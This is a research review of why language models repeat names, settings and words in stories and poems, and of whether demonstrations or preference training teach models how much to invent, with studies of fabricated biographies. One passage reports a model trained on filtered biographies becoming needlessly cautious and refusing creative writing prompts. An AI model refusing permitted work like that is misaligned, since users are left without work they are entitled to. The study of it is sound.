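Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the reason language models reuse the same names, settings and occupations in their stories, a habit many users had noticed. They sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Think version of OLMo 7B. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. The other words included the name Elara and occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian.

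Each model had its own favourites within this set. Gemini used Elias far more than the others did, and OLMo preferred Elara. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The words are rare in human fiction. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels, and the words are also rare in amateur stories from Reddit and in OLMo's pretraining data. Hamilton and Mimno then used a classifier to find the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data. It identified 78,958 stories, of which 3,053, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The breakdown by stage, which covers slightly fewer of these, was as follows:

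| Training data | Share with one of the 11 words | Stories with one of the words | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% | 2,092 | 68,674 |
| DPO | 8.0% | 548 | 6,876 |
| RL | 10.9% | 370 | 3,408 |

These counts are evidence against the idea that a model simply copies its most common reference answers. Much of the fiction in the post-training data was fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it was adult. A model that copied the most common kind of story would write fan fiction. Instead, OLMo used the name "Elara" about 60 times as often as its post-training stories did, and the word "lighthouse" about 190 times as often.

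A model could still be copying its training data in a subtler way. SFT teaches a model which answers go with which prompts, and most people who ask for fan fiction name the characters they want. If the training data contain only a few bare requests for a story, and many of their answers are about lighthouses, a model could learn them correctly and still seem to exaggerate a rare theme. The words were already unevenly spread, appearing in 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but in 20.4% of those in a dataset for following several constraints at once. Hamilton and Mimno did not count the words separately for bare requests.

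### What the rising percentages can and cannot explain

The share of stories with these words is highest in the data for the later stages, which suggests that preference training and RL strengthened the habit. Preference training could make a rare habit common even if the difference in reward is small. For example, if 4% of a model's stories contain one of the words after SFT, and these stories receive rewards 0.26 higher than the rest, the formula in section 6 with β at 0.05 predicts that their share would rise to 88%.

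That calculation shows only that strong amplification is possible. By count, about 70% of the stories with these words were in the SFT data. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the preferred answers. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs would not specifically push the model to write about them. In RL, a model learns from answers it writes itself, so a story in the RL data is not a demonstration for it to imitate.

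Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking each public checkpoint for stories to see when the lighthouses appear, which would take little compute, or by retraining the model without the 3,053 stories. Hamilton and Mimno did neither and leave the cause open. They speculate that post-training favours the safest stories in the data, since a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper involves no copyrighted characters or sexual content.

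Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, overstate the lighthouse study's findings when they describe it as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents. Finding a word in the training data does not show that those documents caused the model to overuse it. In their own study, they collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and measured how often two randomly chosen characters had the same name. The average was 7.3%, about what one would expect if there were only 14 equally common names. When they banned the overused names, the models began to overuse others, and fewer than half as many of the names were ones that real people have. This suggests that deleting the source documents might not help much.

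Another approach worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names by verbalized sampling (section 6), and software chose among them. This alone reduced repetition by 89%, and penalising names already used in other stories brought the reduction to 95%. The models could therefore produce plenty of other names, but rarely used them when writing normally. The same may be true of settings and plots, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test.

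### Openings and emotional arcs

Repeated names are easy to count and therefore easy to fix. But a model could use a new name and setting in every story and still always begin with the weather and end with hope. Measures based on wording or embeddings might not detect this repeated structure, and several of the training methods in section 5 used such measures to decide which stories to reward.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested for this kind of repetition and reports that stories became more uniform in their type of opening and emotional arc, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that people have unstated preferences, such as a slight liking for one kind of opening, which training exploits and amplifies. This resembles the typicality bias in section 6, but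 applies to a story's structure instead of the familiarity of its wording. If the result holds up, a method that increases the distance between embeddings may still leave much of the sameness that readers notice.

### More than a million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied repetition on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, used language models to write roughly 70,000 different prompts, and gave these to 16 open-weight models, which produced 1,130,888 poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One Ministral model used it in 65%, and the Ministral family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

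Other habits were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Such differences complicate the idea that all models are converging on the same few texts, which the shared lighthouses seem to support. Some habits may come from data that many companies use, and others from one company's own training.

The models could also use far more words than they normally did. Even the model with the smallest range produced 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words, but in every model the most common 1% of pairs accounted for at least 30% of all uses. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness. The pattern suggests that post-training made the rarer choices less likely without removing them, which would explain why asking for several sets of names works so well.

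The comparison with human poets is less reliable. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of uses in the models' poems and 25% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. But each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and larger collections contain many more words that occur only once or twice. These rare words enlarge the vocabulary, so the top 1% includes more words and covers a larger share of the text. A fair comparison would use samples of the same size, on the same topics and in the same forms.

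Matthews and Hamilton tested only fully trained models, so their results cannot identify which stage created the habits. Their comparison is still a useful check on the OLMo studies, which followed a single family through its training. Of the 16 models, the two from the OLMo family had the smallest overlap in vocabulary between poems of the same form on the same topic, at just under 10%. Two small Qwen3 models had the largest, at about 15%. OLMo is therefore among the less repetitive families, at least in the wording of poems, and the loss of variety at each stage could be larger in others.

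## 2023 to 2026: can demonstrations teach how much to invent?

The studies in section 7 treat repetition as a fault. It usually is one in stories, but it can be desirable in factual replies, because a model that names a different birthplace each time someone asks about the same person is wrong nearly every time. The same chat model has to write both stories and factual replies, so it has to infer from each prompt how much to make up. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether demonstrations can teach this.

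### Three requests

A parent asks for a bedtime story about a fox. A bride's brother asks for a wedding toast and supplies the facts: the couple met when Tom reversed into Priya's car, and they now run a bakery. A student asks for a biography of Diego Suarez, a little-known garden designer.

The right amount of invention here means both how much an answer should add beyond what the prompt and known facts supply and how widely answers to the same prompt should vary.

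| Request | What an answer may add | How answers may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | Nearly everything | Plot, characters, setting, tone |
| Wedding toast | Jokes, comparisons and good wishes, but no new events | Structure, jokes, emphasis |
| Biography | Nothing | Wording and choice of facts, but not the facts themselves |

How much a model invents is separate from how much its responses vary. A model that told every child the same made-up story about a fox would invent the right amount but have no variety. Toasts to a couple can vary a great deal without inventing any events in the couple's history.

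A demonstration of the toast gives one example of how much to add. Comparing it with the prompt might show that the writer added two jokes and no events, but not whether five jokes would have been too many. A single toast also gives no direct information about variety.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sorts requests similarly. Text-grounded requests supply the facts, knowledge-seeking requests rely on what the model has learned, and creative requests ask for something new. The toast is partly text-grounded and partly creative, so a model has to stick to the supplied facts in some parts of the answer and invent in others.

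### Which differences matter for each task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests more finely, according to the kind of variety that each calls for:

| Type of task | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
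| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
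| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

The fox story belongs under creative writing and the biography under encyclopedic questions. The toast is harder to classify because it is creative writing in which some of the content must stay fixed. The categories describe how answers should differ, but not how much each answer may add.

To test the categories, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half used their own sense of a meaningful difference, and half used the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90. Language model judges given the category and its definition had a correlation of 0.93 with the people who used their own sense, compared with 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for a measure of vocabulary.

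The 0.93 figure overstates how well the method works for fiction. On creative writing, the three judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, while embeddings scored 0.79. With only 15 pairs per category, these differences could be due to chance. The judges' clearest advantage was on questions with one correct answer, where they scored 1.00 and embeddings scored 0.43. Knowing the type of task seems to help the judges most when they need to ignore differences in wording.

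Jain and colleagues also used the categories to generate answers. They had the model classify the prompt, then asked it for answers that differed in the way that suited the category. On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers in five attempts. With the new method, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only one. Commercial models classified about 85% of prompts correctly, but open-weight models managed only about half, so a small model may be unable to tell which kind of variety a prompt calls for.

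### The case against demonstrations

SFT has no graded penalty for adding too much or too little. Suppose that 98% of the time, two models write toasts exactly as people do. In the other 2%, one tells a clumsy joke and the other invents an affair between Tom and a bridesmaid. The invented affair would upset the couple far more, but if no human toast contains either mistake, both models have the same SFT loss, about 0.02 nats above the minimum. This is because the loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the toasts people wrote.

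Goldberg argues more generally that demonstrations provide only positive feedback, so a careless demonstrator can leave out the examples that would correct a wrong conclusion. A learner that tries its own answers and receives corrections can discover the mistake. Goldberg is less convinced by the complaint that SFT penalises harmless departures from the reference, because supervised training works well in practice.

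Users who send the same prompt may also want different things. Suppose 70% of users who send the toast prompt want only the facts they supplied, and 30% want a comic tall story as well. A model that produces the two kinds of toast in these proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of users, while a model that always uses only the facts satisfies 70%. More demonstrations would not get either model to 100%, because nothing in the prompt shows which kind of user sent it.

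The best-known objection is that even correct demonstrations can teach a model to fabricate, if the writer knows facts that the model does not. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, explained this in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News published a recording, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and the technology news site The Decoder summarised the lecture. If a base model has learned that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to use what it knows. But if the model has never encountered the film *Solo*, a demonstration that correctly names it as the spin-off about Han Solo teaches the model to answer without knowing.

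An earlier blog post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes what a perfect imitator would do in this situation. Let z be a fact that the writer has and the model lacks, such as Suarez's birthplace. The model's best prediction of the writer's answer y to prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing a birthplace and stating the guess as fact. If 20 towns seem equally likely, the model is right 5% of the time but sounds certain every time. The same process that fabricates a birthplace produces useful invention in the bedtime story, where the parent wants the model to pick a plausible village for the fox and describe it with confidence.

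Schulman thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so required reinforcement learning. Goldberg agreed, because the people who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows.

A reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed less fabrication after SFT than after RLHF. But those results came from tasks where the prompt contains the facts (section 1), so they are relevant to the toast. Schulman's argument is about the biography.

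### Experiments on fabrication

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument with short factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S base model never gave the correct answer in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

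The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula described most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a fraction of the whole dataset. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves scores 36.4%.

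The harm came mainly from repeated passes over the data. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes, and 25.8% after 50. Over the same period, its accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. This may not be the mechanism Schulman described, because training could have damaged existing knowledge without teaching the model to guess.

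*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers more direct support. It reports that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions. Replacing those training answers with "I don't know" can therefore lead the model to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested biographies. They took 3,468 prompts with answers from a crowd-written dataset and had a language model break the answers into separate claims. To check whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could reliably recall each factual claim, they asked it five questions, twice each. It failed on about a fifth of the claims. A language model then rewrote the demonstration answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

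The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each for biographies of 500 people:

| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that both models made about ten supported claims per biography they wrote, but that the number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 18 in the first model to about eight in the second. Part of the improvement came from declining difficult cases, since the second model wrote biographies of only half as many people.

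In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same but changed which factual claims the other answers contained. With only known claims, the trained model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. With only unknown claims, it refused four, and 39.1% were supported. The answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, but this is still good evidence that unfamiliar facts in demonstrations encourage fabrication.

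It is also evidence that SFT can teach a model when to refuse. All three versions contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained on known claims learned to refuse often. The demonstrations worked because Becker and colleagues had first tested what this base model knew. Replacing the human answers with the base model's own did not help, because those contained errors too.

The model trained on rewritten answers was also needlessly cautious on a test of instruction following, where it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative writing tasks. Training a model to fabricate less in biographies could therefore make it less willing to write fiction.

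### When demonstrations could be enough

These objections have a good reply in principle. As section 2 showed, one randomly chosen answer for each of many prompts is enough to estimate the writers' whole distribution. If that distribution is the right one, a model that matches it adds the right amount and varies by the right amount. Such a model also makes no errors, so graded penalties are unnecessary.

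This reply depends on several conditions that often fail in practice:

| Condition | How it fails |
|---|---|
| The prompt shows how much the user wants the model to add | Users with different wishes send the same words |
| The demonstrations are a fair sample of the answers users should get | One chat model writes them all, or raters keep only their favourites |
| The model has all the facts the writer used | Writers know or look up facts that the model lacks |
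| The model learns the whole distribution and applies it to the right requests | It memorises answers, or carries habits from one task to another |

Even a small failure matters because the model then copies the writers imperfectly, and SFT treats its harmless and serious mistakes alike.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to meet the first condition by stating the desired level of accuracy in the prompt. They asked Mistral 7B for biographies and had it estimate its confidence in each fact. They then removed the least certain facts until the rest reached a given level of accuracy. This gave 3,302 demonstrations, up to ten per person, at accuracy levels from 10% to 100%.

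After fine-tuning on these, the model met a target of 80% accuracy in 18.7% of new biographies, compared with 15.9% for the original model with no target in the prompt. For a target of 90%, the figure rose from 5.5% to 12.6%, and for 100% it rose from zero to 23.6%. Stating the target without the extra training didn't help at any of these levels.

Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to respond to a stated limit on fabrication, but in this case they did so poorly. Given these results, a user who wanted 90% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors also meets the 90% target.

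Demonstrations can also teach variety if the training data contain it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the proportions of people who chose each answer in opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's proportions and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that were not in the training data. This was nearly as good as using the survey results to choose the best temperature for each question, which gave 0.11.

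Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, most of them only a word or two long. The model then matched the range of human answers somewhat better, but it ended about a third of its short stories too early. It told a wider range of jokes, but usually without the punchline. The experiment was small, but it illustrates the last condition in the table, because the model learned to be brief as well as varied, even when asked for a story.

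A single word in the prompt, such as "fictional", can change how much variety is right. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models to spread their probability over more answers, then asked for short biographies of fictional people. In five samples, the original Llama 2 model repeated a birth date, a birthplace and professions, while the fine-tuned models gave more varied ones. If the birth date of a real person such as Suarez varied from answer to answer, most of the dates would be false.

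### Marking where the model may invent

A demonstration could also mark which parts of an answer leave room for invention. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) did this in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* by tagging the more creative passages. For each of 4,000 writing prompts, they had a base model and a chat model generate three answers together. The chat model supplied punctuation and any word where the choice was fairly certain, and the base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible. The tags marked the start and end of the base model's passages.

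Sahu and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model on these 12,000 answers. The fine-tuned model inserts the tags itself when it writes a new story, so it no longer needs the base model. For comparison, they trained another copy of the chat model on the same answers without the tags.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the plot measure, a language model reduces each story to a graph of characters, places and events, and estimates how much of the graph would have to change to turn one story into another.

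| Version | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Difference in plot | Writing quality (1–10) | Relevance to prompt (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.309 | 2.91 | 0.366 | 5.93 | 3.99 |
| Two models together | 0.255 | 3.50 | 0.374 | 5.73 | 3.41 |
| Trained without tags | 0.444 | 3.98 | 0.523 | 5.85 | 3.42 |
| Trained with tags | 0.458 | 4.75 | 0.545 | 6.65 | 3.39 |

Training on the mixed answers without tags produced about 90% of the gain in embedding distance and in plot differences. The tags mattered more for the Vendi score and writing quality. They helped less with the largest model, Qwen3 32B, whose writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32 with tags and to 5.76 without them.

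Three annotators compared sets of five stories from the Llama chat model and the version trained with tags. They judged the tagged version more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%. They disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those judgements out.

These results show that SFT can restore variety to a chat model's stories, but not that the model has learned where invention is appropriate, because the base model took over wherever the next word was uncertain. In a biography of Suarez, the birthplace is uncertain too, so the same rule would give the model the most freedom on a fact it shouldn't invent. Sahu and colleagues tested stories and mathematics but not factual writing. The drop in relevance could also be a problem for the toast, which has to keep to the facts in the prompt.

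### Do preferences escape the same problems?

One clear advantage of preference training over demonstrations is that people judge the model's own answers. If the model invents a birthplace for Suarez and a rater notices, training can make that answer less likely.

Goldberg suggests a graded reward, with high scores for correct answers, fairly low scores for admitting ignorance and strongly negative scores for errors. If the scores are 1, 0 and −3, for example, stating a fact earns more on average than leaving it out only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The same rule would penalise every statement about the fox in the bedtime story, so the reward has to depend on the type of request.

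In 2023, Meta published encouraging evidence of this from its now outdated Llama 2-Chat models. It sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at 15 temperatures between 0.1 and 1.5. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", raising the temperature still increased variety after RLHF, much as it had after SFT. On factual prompts, raising the temperature had less effect with each round of RLHF, as the model learned to give the same answer even at higher temperatures.

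This suggests that preference judgements can teach a model to vary its answers to some requests and not others. But Meta used only 20 prompts and measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares wording. On creative prompts, the model may have varied its phrasing more than its ideas, as Peeperkorn and colleagues' later test of Llama 2-Chat suggests (section 1).

Meta's researchers also changed their view of demonstrations after working with annotators. Annotators wrote very differently from one another, and SFT copied this variety, including the worst answers. The annotators' writing skill also limited how good the model could become. They were more consistent when comparing two answers, and could recognise better writing than they could produce. Training on these comparisons gradually removed the worst answers. For stories, though, annotators might rate an answer low because it is unusual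 rather than bad.

More recent evidence about biographies comes from the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which Becker and colleagues tested on the same 500 people:

| Last training stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

DPO raised both the share and the total number of supported claims, even though the model refused many more requests. For this model, DPO therefore did the most to reduce fabrication, while SFT did the most to narrow its stories (section 7). DPO made little difference on a broader test of real people, places and things, where 77.9% of the SFT model's claims already had support.

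The people and models that judge answers can also lack facts. Schulman noted that raters often don't have the information to check a claim and may reward whatever sounds right. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* reports that reward models make factual errors too, which can seriously weaken training meant to improve biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that some answers about Suarez from a model trained with a factuality reward drifted to other subjects but still scored high because their statements were true.

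Rankings also only partly measure how bad a mistake is. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave little indication of how much better. If every rater prefers a good toast both to one with a clumsy joke and to one with an invented affair, the two sets of comparisons look the same. Raters would have to compare the two bad toasts directly, or give scores, to show that the affair is worse.

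Training on preferences does not solve the problem of users wanting different things, and can make it worse. If 70% of raters prefer the factual toast to the tall story, a reward model that fits their choices will score the factual toast higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the formula in section 6 then multiplies the odds of the factual toast over the tall story by more than 20 million. SFT would have kept the split at 70/30.

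Ratings of single answers also don't show how much a set of answers should vary. For example, a rater can give a fox story full marks without indicating whether the next child should hear the same one. Demonstrations at least record a range of stories across many prompts, but preference training needs a separate measure of variety to preserve that range.

### Asking for something different

A narrow default would matter less if users could get something else by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training on one kind of answer weakens a model's ability to adopt a perspective when the prompt explicitly tells it to. They call this ability in-context steerability.

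Their experiments concerned values, not stories. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, such as one favouring individual freedom and one favouring the group. They trained models to choose the same side every time, then tested them on new questions. Some prompts were neutral, and others included an instruction to take a particular side.

With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral prompts. As training continued, they became worse at following instructions to take the other side. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further. The models could follow these instructions for longer when they answered in their own words. Some that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it, though this also declined with further training.

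Most failures occurred on questions where the model also could not identify which option matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 a little extra training on that identification task alone. Its steerability on new questions rose from almost zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed the same. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain part of the improvement, but the ability was evidently easy to restore.

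For fiction, the equivalent would be a model trained only on gentle fox stories that could no longer write a frightening one on request. The chat models in other studies have not become this limited. In Jain and colleagues' tests, all five models gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts when the request named what should change, such as genre or point of view, than when it asked for diversity in general. These models were trained on much broader data than the one-sided sets in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

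Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to make the default itself more varied. A developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the reward while keeping the model's answers close to those proportions. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each perspective appears, not the relative probabilities of the answers within it. The new shares are

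share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the target. The same formula could apply to plots. If ordinary RLHF would produce 98% happy endings and 2% sad ones, and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 gives 87.5% and 12.5%.

The method has had only a preliminary test, on values. Someone also has to choose the target proportions, which neither demonstrations nor preferences supply. In practice, Dierking and colleagues compare the proportions with the target across many prompts combined, not for each prompt. That suits a company that wants its users as a whole to receive a range of answers, but it would not guarantee a new story for a parent who types the same request every night.
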